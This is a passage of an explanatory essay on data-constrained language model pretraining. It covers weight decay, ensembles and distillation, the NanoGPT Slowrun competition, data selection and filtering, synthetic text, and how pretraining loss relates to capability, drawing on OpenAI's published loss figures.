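Other researchers have confirmed that strong weight decay helps. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced the overfitting penalty in their scaling law by about 70 percent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* covers 20 combinations of model size and amount of text, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens. The best weight decay was far above 0.1 in every case. For a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, tuning lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

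The same experiments showed that most of the advantage diffusion language models had earlier seemed to have on repeated text came from a poorly regularized baseline. Diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, one reached a loss of 3.60 and seemed much better suited to repeated text than an ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model was about as good at 3.42. A diffusion model's figure is an upper bound on its true loss.

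Adding masking to an ordinary model still helped a little. Training on both the original text and a randomly masked copy lowered the loss by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, which the paper estimates is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The largest benchmark gain, from 45 to 55 percent on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, is weak evidence because guessing scores 50 percent.

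The best weight decay depends on how much text there is for each parameter. Kim and colleagues found that it rises with model size and falls with the number of tokens. When they increased both together, the best value stayed near 0.8. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had one distinct token for every seven parameters. Many released models have hundreds of tokens per parameter, so a value of 3.2 would probably be far too high for them.

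### The asymptote as a measure

With unlimited computation, there is no natural model size at which to compare two recipes. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the losses that the recipes would approach as models grow without bound. For the tuned single models, they fitted this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The asymptote is 3.43 nats. At 1.4 billion parameters, the curve is already within 0.04 of it, so this estimate requires little extrapolation. However, the fit estimates three constants from only four model sizes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with different random seeds, the asymptote changed by at most 0.02.

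The choice of formula is another source of uncertainty. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and text, which implies that extra text lowers the loss of a small model as much as that of a large one. In the 20 combinations in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, large models gained more. The paper proposes a formula called SoftQ, in which the two limits interact:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

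U is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ controls how strongly the tighter of the two limits dominates. On Kim and colleagues' data, SoftQ had a typical error of 0.008 nats, compared with 0.040 for the Chinchilla form. However, SoftQ's fitted value of E, the loss with unlimited text and an unlimited model, is 0.31 nats, while Kim and colleagues' fits put it between 1.89 and 1.96. SoftQ can therefore be accurate within the measured range and still predict poorly far beyond it.

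### Averaging several models

To build an ensemble, Kim and colleagues train K models on the same text with different random starting weights and data orders. They then average the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The result is a geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each token y:

p(y) = [p₁(y) · p₂(y) · … · p_K(y)]^(1/K) / Z

Z is the sum of the geometric means over the vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the ensemble's loss on each token:

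Ensemble loss = average loss of the members + ln Z

Z is never greater than 1, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member. Z equals 1 only if all members make identical predictions, and it shrinks as they disagree more.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and two models give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.916, which average 0.511. The geometric means are 0.600 for the correct token and 0.245 for the other. These sum to Z = 0.845, so the ensemble gives the correct token a probability of 0.71. Its loss is 0.342, which is 0.169 below the members' average. The first model alone has a lower loss on this token, but over a whole text the models make different errors often enough that the ensemble has a lower loss than any of them.

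For ensembles of K models with 300 million parameters each, the gap between the loss and its asymptote shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. The asymptote was 3.34, lower than the 3.43 asymptote for a single model as its parameter count grows. An ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43.

The best settings for a single model aren't the best for a member of a large ensemble. Doubling the number of epochs and halving the weight decay raised the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.71 but lowered the ensemble's asymptotic loss from 3.34 to 3.27. The gain from disagreement in the equation above rose from 0.23 to 0.44 nats, which more than offset the 0.14-nat increase in each member's loss. If the gap between the ensemble's loss and its asymptote shrinks exactly as 1/K with K members, the more overfitted models make the better ensemble once there are more than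 three of them.

### Why several models beat one larger model

Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a 2023 theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. The theory supposes that data has a "multi-view" structure, in which several clues each allow mostly correct predictions but using all of them is best. For example, a model might predict the word "goalkeeper" from an article's subject or from a player's name earlier in the sentence. A single model tends to learn one clue and neglect the others. Separately trained models may learn different clues, and their average uses them all.

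Training the models separately seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, updating them all to improve their combined prediction, the ten together were only 0.02 nats better than a single model. Varying only the data order, or only the starting weights, produced most of the ensemble's benefit.

But the theory was developed for classification, and a simpler explanation also fits. If each model's predictions contain random errors that are partly independent, averaging K models reduces the variance of those errors in proportion to 1/K, which is roughly how the losses fell. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

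### The fivefold data saving

Larger members make better ensembles, so Kim and colleagues also estimated the loss when both the number of members and their size grow without limit. For each of four model sizes, they trained up to five members and extrapolated the loss to infinitely many. They then fitted a second curve through those four limits and extrapolated to infinitely large models, which gave an estimated loss of 3.17.

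They tuned the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens to convert losses into data multipliers. The standard recipe also repeats text for the best number of epochs, but it uses a weight decay of 0.1.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data multiplier | Extrapolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | No |
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters, tuned weight decay | About 3.46 | 2.09 | No |
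| One model, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 | Yes |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | About 3 | Yes |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 | About 3.6 | Yes |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | About 3.26 | 3.75 | No |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 | Yes, twice |

The fivefold figure depends on the double extrapolation, which Kim and colleagues consider noisy. If the true limit were 0.05 nats higher or lower than 3.17, the multiplier would change by 15 to 19 percent. The 3.75-fold figure for five actual models is more reliable. The standard recipe's side of the comparison is also solid, because 5.17 times 200 million is about 1 billion tokens, well within the range on which they measured that recipe. They also found a multiplier of roughly 5 at each of the larger text sizes, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

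Stronger weight decay alone accounts for a multiplier of about 2 and adds no compute to each training step. The rest comes from training several models, all of which must run for every token the ensemble generates.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which can avoid the extra compute needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models as the teacher to generate 10 billion tokens of text without a prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the original and generated text, with nine generated tokens for every real one in each pass.

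| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight | 3.32 |
| Student of the ensemble | 3.36 |

The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth as much computation to run. It also beat the 3.43 asymptote for single models trained on the original text alone. But training the eight teachers, generating the text and training the student took roughly 27 times as much computation in total as training the best single model.

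Even a single model can be distilled into a better one of the same size. One of the overfitted ensemble members had a loss of 3.71. A new model of the same size, trained on the original text plus text generated by that member, reached 3.43. A student trained only on the generated text did much worse, at 4.07, so the generated text can't replace the original. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a student of the same size as its teacher is an implicit ensemble of two models, because it combines what the teacher learned with what the student learns from its own random initialization.

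Students also need suitable weight decay. Kim and colleagues' students did best at the ordinary 0.1, perhaps because most of their training text was generated and was repeated less often. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026), a 135-million-parameter student trained for 16 passes over 262 million tokens. Its loss ranged from 3.17 to 3.22 depending on the weight decay, compared with about 3.13 for one pass over 4.2 billion distinct tokens. With the best setting, repetition raised the loss by only about 0.04 nats.

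### Benchmarks and mathematics

Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by held-out loss and ran benchmarks only at the end. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, their best ensemble did 9 percent better on average than the best model with ordinary weight decay. The ensemble scored 64.4 percent, compared with 60.7 for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay and 62.2 for the distilled 300-million-parameter student.

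They also tried the approach on an already pretrained model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text and compared the result with that of training on the whole collection.

| Continued training | Average score on three mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
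| The same, with smaller batches | 34.5 |
| The same, for four epochs | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| One model with the averaged weights of the eight | 41.3 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble beat the model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, which the paper reports as a 17.5-fold data saving. This figure overstates what ensembles achieve, because smaller batches alone contributed 3.9 of the 10 points gained on 4 billion tokens. The 73-billion-token run kept the original large batches and might also have scored higher with smaller ones. Strong weight decay didn't help in this experiment. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper leaves the result out of its abstract and main text.

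Averaging the eight models' weights instead of their predictions gave a slightly higher score and a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the eight. This works because all eight started from the same pretrained weights. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of models trained from scratch, the averaged model scored close to chance.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public competition on the same problem. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest held-out loss wins. The main track limits computation only by a practical ceiling of 64 H100 GPUs for a week. Other tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight GPUs.

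Q Labs chose Muon after it beat AdamW, SOAP and MAGMA over several epochs. They give no losses for this comparison, so the size of Muon's advantage on a fixed text is unknown. When they tried larger models without strong regularization, a 1.4-billion-parameter model beat one with 2.7 billion, but the larger model won with heavy weight decay, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped further.

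The table shows how the record on the main track fell in 2026. The multipliers come from a reference curve for nanochat, a public training recipe. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists this curve for 100 million to 2 billion tokens.

| Date | Main change | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One model with 2.7 billion parameters, weight decay 1.6 | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| February 27 | Ensemble of eight | 3.264 | 5.2 |
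| March 4 | Changes to the architecture | 3.185 | 6.4 |
| March 7 | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| March 19 | Some layers run several times, more tuning | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| April 23 | More models, further architectural changes | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | q0, 960 epochs in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Q Labs originally gave the first entry a multiplier of 2.4, not 3.9, so the early figures depend on the reference used. In March, Q Labs announced a multiplier of 10 for an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total.

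These multipliers are not comparable with Kim and colleagues' because the nanochat reference is much easier to beat. Its loss at 100 million tokens is 4.73. On the same amount of text, the q0 model reaches 3.80 after one ordinary epoch, a multiplier of 2.3, and 3.365 after four, a multiplier of 4.0. A better model and repetition therefore account for a factor of 4 without any ensemble, which leaves a factor of about 3.

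The later records also took much more compute. The first entry took 47 minutes on eight GPUs and cost about $12. The April record took 68 hours on 32 GPUs, nearly 350 times as much GPU time, and its data multiplier was about three times as high. Contestants on the one-hour track lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 over the same two months, which raised the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1 with only about 25 percent more training time.

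The shorter tracks give some idea of how much better optimizers and regularization can each still improve results on a fixed text. A newer version of Muon lowered the record by 0.003 nats on the one-hour track and 0.009 on the two-hour track. Varying the weight decay during training and adjusting the learning rate schedule together lowered it by 0.009 and 0.038. All of these entries already used Muon, so the comparison leaves out any gain from Muon over AdamW.

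### Cheaper ensembles

Training every ensemble member from scratch wastes compute, so *q0* collects many members from a few long runs. It raises the learning rate, lowers it over two epochs, saves a copy of the model (a snapshot) and repeats the cycle. Raising the learning rate moves the weights far enough that successive snapshots make different errors. After the first eight snapshots, each new one also learns to match the predictions of the one before it. Finally, *q0* uses a separate sample of about 132,000 tokens to set how much each snapshot counts in the average.

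Mandal and colleagues compared q0 with eight independent models trained for 32 epochs each, or 256 epochs in total. The independent models reached a loss of 3.048. With the same total number of epochs, q0 reached 3.003, and it matched the independent models after about 56 epochs. Without the distillation step, q0's loss at 256 epochs was 3.028.

The learned weights also show that an ensemble benefits from snapshots that make different errors. When Mandal and colleagues limited the ensemble to eight snapshots, only two of those chosen were among the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six were worse on their own but corrected errors that the best snapshots shared.

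An ensemble can be a bad choice when computation is limited. With a total of four epochs, one model trained for all four reached 3.365, which is better than the 3.687 reached by an ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each. Ensembles become useful once more epochs no longer help a single model.

The best 256-epoch result used an ensemble of 128 snapshots, so each generated token would require 128 passes through a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Ensembles of 16 were only slightly worse, but 16 passes per token is still too much computation for most uses. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model but haven't tried it.

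### Larger texts and longer runs

Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on texts of at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 of the number used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. Q Labs chose a text of 100 million tokens to make it practical for contestants to try unusual methods, and describes the behavior at larger scale as an open question.

Batch size is one obstacle to scaling up. Kim and colleagues found that smaller batches gave lower losses, and they used the smallest practical on their hardware, about 262,000 tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) confirms that batch size affects the lowest loss achievable on a fixed text. It also reports gains from regrouping the text into new sequences each epoch and from using the same embeddings for input and output, with weight decay applied to them. Kim and colleagues kept the same sequences in the same order throughout, so their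 recipe could probably be improved. In the Slowrun, the first improvement on the one-hour track was reshuffling the text each epoch, which lowered the loss by 0.026.

But small batches mean many steps, and steps can't run in parallel. Sixteen epochs over Kim and colleagues' text took about 12,800 steps. With the same batch size, sixteen epochs over 1 trillion tokens would take 61 million steps, or nearly two years at one step per second. Longer runs can use larger batches, so the real number would be lower. Still, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that the settings with the lowest loss can require too many sequential steps to be practical, so a developer with a deadline has to accept a higher loss. Its results come from AdamW and models that activate every parameter for every token, and according to the paper, mixtures of experts could change them.

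## Selecting and rewriting text as the rival source of gains

The number of tokens a model needs depends on its training text as well as its optimizer. Developers can filter out poor text before training, select passages while the model trains, or use a language model to rewrite text and generate more of it. Any of these can produce a data multiplier above 1 without a better optimizer. If a developer changes both the text and the training method, readers can easily credit the method with a gain that came from the text.

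### When text and method change together

Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, trained a 430-million-parameter model on 72 billion tokens, and it averaged 57.4 percent on five benchmarks. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 averaged 58.6 percent after training on 4 trillion tokens, about 56 times as many. Grigorev used a variant of Muon and several architectural changes, but also trained on strictly filtered educational text, synthetic textbooks and, near the end, instructions with answers.

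A second run used the same text without the new optimizer and architecture, and its loss was 2.438 instead of 2.328. Under the Chinchilla constants, that difference is equivalent to a data multiplier of about 3.5, so most of the 56-fold saving must have other causes. These include better text and IMU-1's slightly larger size. SmolLM2 had also trained on about 11,000 tokens per parameter, so its last trillion tokens probably added little.

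The same uncertainty applies to the leading labs. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The trend in loss alone doesn't show how much of this acceleration came from better text and how much from better methods.

### Choosing text during training

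A typical filter scores each document once, before training, and discards those with low scores. But the most useful text for a model may change as it learns. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, instead score candidate text at every step. They estimate how much the optimizer's update from each candidate would lower the loss on a small set of reference text:

- Read a group of candidate sequences, such as 32, and calculate the gradient for each one from its first 512 tokens.
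- Apply the optimizer's preconditioning to each gradient. The result, u, is approximately the update that the sequence would cause.
- Give each sequence the score U = η⟨u, g⟩ − η²⟨u, S⟩. Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the reference text, and S is the sum of the updates from sequences already selected. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
- Draw sequences at random, favoring those with high scores, and train on half of the group.

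The first term of the score rewards updates that help on the reference text. The second penalizes sequences that would repeat the effect of those already selected.

Earlier methods used the raw gradient in place of u, which can give a different ranking. Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 1) along a strong and a weak direction, and the optimizer multiplies the strong direction by 0.1 and the weak one by 10. Text A has the gradient (8, 0) and text B has (2, 0.2). By raw gradient, A scores 8 and B scores 2.2. After preconditioning, the updates are (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 2), so A scores 0.8 and B still scores 2.2. Ranking by raw gradient therefore favors A, which is right for gradient descent, but this optimizer would gain more from B.

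The score is an approximation. Its second term assumes the loss is equally curved in every direction, although preconditioning helps because the curvature is uneven. OPUS also compresses each gradient matrix, which can have over 10 million entries, into 8,192 numbers. Calculating the scores directly would make training take more than 3.5 times as long, but with compression and other shortcuts, OPUS adds 4.7 percent to the training time.

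### How much OPUS saves

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with Muon on 30 billion tokens of web text from a pool of 3 trillion. Selecting the text with OPUS gave an average score of 41.75 percent over ten benchmarks, compared with 40.29 percent for random selection. But much of the difference comes from WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. OPUS scored 48.1 percent on WSC and random selection scored 36.5 percent, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The table also shows the averages without WSC.

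| Selection method | Training tokens | Average (%) | Average without WSC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| OPUS, always taking the highest scores | 30 billion | 40.49 | 40.92 |
| OPUS, ordinary reference text | 30 billion | 41.03 | 41.42 |
| OPUS, reference text similar to the benchmarks | 30 billion | 41.75 | 41.05 |
| Random | 60 billion | 41.29 | 41.61 |

With the WSC benchmark excluded, the main version of OPUS beats random selection by only 0.3 points and does worse than random selection given twice as many tokens. It also has an advantage because Wang and colleagues chose reference text that resembles the benchmark questions. The version with ordinary reference text beats random selection by 0.7 points, again excluding WSC.

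The loss measurements are more favorable. Averaged over ten subject areas, GPT-2 XL reached 3.26 with OPUS and 3.37 with random selection. The paper calls these figures perplexities, but they are in the usual range for losses. Under the Chinchilla constants, the difference equals a data multiplier of about 2.5. For GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, the losses were 3.35 and 3.38, a multiplier of only about 1.3. Choosing the sequences with the highest loss gave 3.28 on GPT-2 XL, so most of that model's gain didn't depend on modeling the optimizer.

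The abstract makes the stronger claim that training on 30 billion selected tokens gave better results than training on all 200 billion, a saving of more than sixfold. In slides for a conference talk, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL needed about 17 billion selected tokens to match the loss from 60 billion random ones, a smaller multiplier of 3.5. If OPUS discards half of the candidates, it has to read about 34 billion tokens to select 17 billion, and counting all of them lowers the multiplier to 1.8.

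Wang and colleagues also continued training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a scientific encyclopedia. The model did better on average on two science benchmarks with 0.5 billion selected tokens than with 3 billion, the size of the whole collection. On individual subjects, OPUS only sometimes beat the full run. The sixfold reduction in tokens also comes from a model that had already finished pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how much text a new model needs.

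### Strict filtering or more text

Discarding half of the candidates makes sense for a developer with more text than the training run can use. When text is limited, a strict filter leaves a smaller amount of unique text, so the developer has to repeat it more often during training.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examines this problem for German, which has much less web text than English. It cites a 2025 finding that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus can beat one pass over an unfiltered corpus ten times as large. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), however, a stricter filter kept less than one-fortieth of the text, and one pass over the raw text beat 32 passes over the filtered part. A less strict filter would probably beat both.

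The number of passes may explain the difference. By the repetition law of Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes over the filtered text are worth about as much as 8 times that amount of new text, but 32 passes are worth only about 14 times. The type of model matters too. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated text than ordinary models and lose their advantage as repetition increases. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so strict filtering, which means more repetition, could hurt them more.

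Both comparisons used roughly equal computation on each side. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which text is best when computation is not the limit. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, tuning the number of steps and the weight decay. They measured the loss on three cleaner datasets, which should have favored filtered text.

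On the smallest sample, Mohri and colleagues tested five filters that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the tokens. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered text. The 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters than without filtering, even after 100 billion training tokens. They suggest that a large model can learn the patterns in poor text without disturbing what it learns from good text, while a small model doesn't have enough capacity for both.

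They tested this explanation by adding junk to the sample. Strings of invented words hurt small models but did less harm to larger ones. Documents with shuffled words even helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens. These documents came from outside the original sample, so they still contained new information about which words occur together. For example, a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related from a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris".

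Larger samples required more computation before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on the smallest sample, three on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never reached that point on the largest sample.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl. They estimate that at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the computation used for Grok 4, training on the whole collection would beat training on the 13 percent that the RefinedWeb filter keeps. They reach about the same figure under two assumptions. Training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with 17 trillion parameters and about 42 epochs, while training for four epochs implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both versions extrapolate from samples at most 1/24,000 as large as the full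 collection. At current levels of computation, Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to help.

False text that looks reliable can harm even a large model. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. Mohri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check web documents related to exam questions in four subjects. In every subject, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, so such errors seem to be fairly rare.

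### Generating more text from a small corpus

A developer with too little text can also use a language model to write more. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes two methods. The first, EntiGraph, helps an already trained model learn a small, specialized collection of documents. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in each document and writes new passages about how they are related. A document that mentions 20 of them has 190 possible pairs, so even a short text can produce many different passages.

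The second method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, starts with a fixed pretraining corpus. A model is trained on pairs of related documents to write one when given the other. It then generates new documents, which are added to the original text for pretraining. Yang uses no text from an existing instruction-tuned model, so the method doesn't copy knowledge from a model trained on more data.

A generator trained only on the original corpus can't add facts that the corpus doesn't contain or imply. If no document gives the year a bridge opened, the generator can't reliably supply it. But it can make existing information easier to learn. One document might say that a company is based in Lyon and another that Lyon is in France. A generated passage could state that the company is based in France, giving the model an explicit statement of a fact the corpus only implied.

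Kim and colleagues' distillation experiments fit this account. Adding generated text to the original lowered a student model's loss, but a student trained only on generated text did much worse. The generated text therefore helped the student learn more from the original but did not preserve everything in it.

A generator trained on other text can add new facts as well as new wording. When it does, a fair measure of token efficiency has to account for the generator's training text. Otherwise, a model could appear to learn a great deal from a million tokens when much of its knowledge came from the trillions of tokens used to train the generator. This caution applies to EntiGraph, which uses a separate language model to write its passages.

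Generated mistakes can also do more harm than ordinary junk, because they may look just like reliable text. Removing them requires something outside the generator, such as the original document, a human reader or a program that checks the answer to a calculation. Such checks can add information, for example by showing which of several proposed solutions is correct.

### Comparing progress in text and methods

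An experiment from September 2026 tried to separate the gains due to better training recipes from those due to better data. The researchers chose one public recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of them. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 1/60,000 of the computation used for Chinchilla. The researchers compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

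At 10^19 FLOP, better text improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold, or about 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold per year. The model improvements included changes to the architecture and learning-rate schedule as well as the optimizer, but not Muon, because OLMo-2 used AdamW.

The advantage of the newer corpora probably came from the quality of their text, not the amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so even the oldest corpus was large enough to avoid repetition.

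If the two gains were fully independent, using the newest text and the newest recipe together would improve compute efficiency about 44-fold. The measured improvement was 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute multipliers overlap, so multiplying them overstates the combined gain.

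The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Training on the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, led to much lower OLMES scores than training on OpenWebText. The researchers think the Pile's specialized text gave little help on questions about general English prose. Tests of programming or law might have ranked the corpora differently. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate, so other settings may have been unsuitable for some of the recipes.

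Tests on small models may overstate the importance of text quality, because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can make use of it. Such tests may also understate the value of better methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that bring little benefit in small runs but become more useful as training computation grows. The September researchers similarly say of their own results that many changes to models mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, for example by preventing instability. A comparison at 10^19 FLOP captures little or none of that benefit.

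Most of the experiment's corpora were different selections from Common Crawl, and it did not test synthetic text or new sources of high-quality data. Better selection can improve a fixed collection only so far, so the 12-fold gain is weak evidence that training text will keep improving at the same rate.

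## From lower loss to greater capability

Data multipliers are based on loss, but developers want models that can write working programs or solve mathematical problems. Loss and capability often improve together. Kim and colleagues' ensembles, for instance, did better on benchmarks as well as on held-out text. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of successive models, figures that labs rarely share. Outsiders can now compare loss with capability in models far larger than those in the optimizer experiments.

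### How loss relates to success on a task

A small change in loss per token adds up over a long passage. A loss of 0.91 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of 0.40 for each correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to a probability of 0.47. Over 100 tokens, the difference is 15 nats, so the model with the lower loss gives the passage a probability about 3 million times as high. One wrong token can ruin a program or a proof, so a modest gain per token could let a model often complete a task that it almost never completed before.

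But the average loss weights all tokens equally. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.55 at each of ten positions. Its loss is 0.60, and the correct token is always the most probable. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 at nine positions and 0.05 at the tenth. Its loss is 0.35, but it gets the tenth token wrong. If a program depends on that token, the second model writes a program that fails, despite having the lower loss.

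*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* (2025) tests how well researchers can predict success on tasks such as mathematics and coding. It measures pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1 percent, pass-at-k is 1 percent for one attempt and 63 percent for 100. The paper compares three ways of predicting the results of a model trained with a lot of computation from those of models trained with less. One uses the amount of training computation, another uses the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the third uses the probability that a model assigns to reference solutions. The third is also a measure of loss, but on solutions to the task instead of ordinary text.

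The choice of text matters because a model can predict one kind well and another badly. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code.

### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a common measure of progress across AI developers and describes pretraining as building a better compressor. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a program that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits. OpenAI measured 13 base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase.

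The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch AI's original index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

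| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and predicts further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Past results can therefore show that lower losses came with new abilities, but they give little basis for predicting the next ones.

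Cotra and Denain, of the research organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, although 机器之心 reports METR's estimate as a range of 4 to 10. If loss kept falling at the faster rate from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two to three months and 0.68 in four.

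The loss in the first line did not fall steadily. Mowshowitz points out that it fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

### Why the loss may have fallen faster

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 5 percent more code on average, a model that predicted code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.956 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 5 percent, even though it looked like less than 1 percent. Correcting for this would raise the early rate of progress to roughly 0.036 nats a year and reduce the sevenfold acceleration to about fourfold. It would not remove the acceleration, because the tokenizer changed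 two years before the break.

The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it. All the models predict the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction and couldn't easily produce a sudden break.

If the break is real, OpenAI may have used more computation, better text or better methods. More computation allows a larger model, more training tokens or both. A change in the text could lower this loss without making the model better at everything, since training on a larger share of code would help it predict held-out code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. Better methods would include better optimizers, as well as changes to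 the architecture and the training objective.

Timing could explain much of the break even if none of these inputs suddenly improved. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Once OpenAI had solved its scaling problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power that earlier models had not used.

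gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the next major pretrained model, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. That leaves time for another scale-up. gw relies on public remarks and guesses about OpenAI's chart and doesn't claim that the account is certain, but considers it the default explanation that METR should have included.

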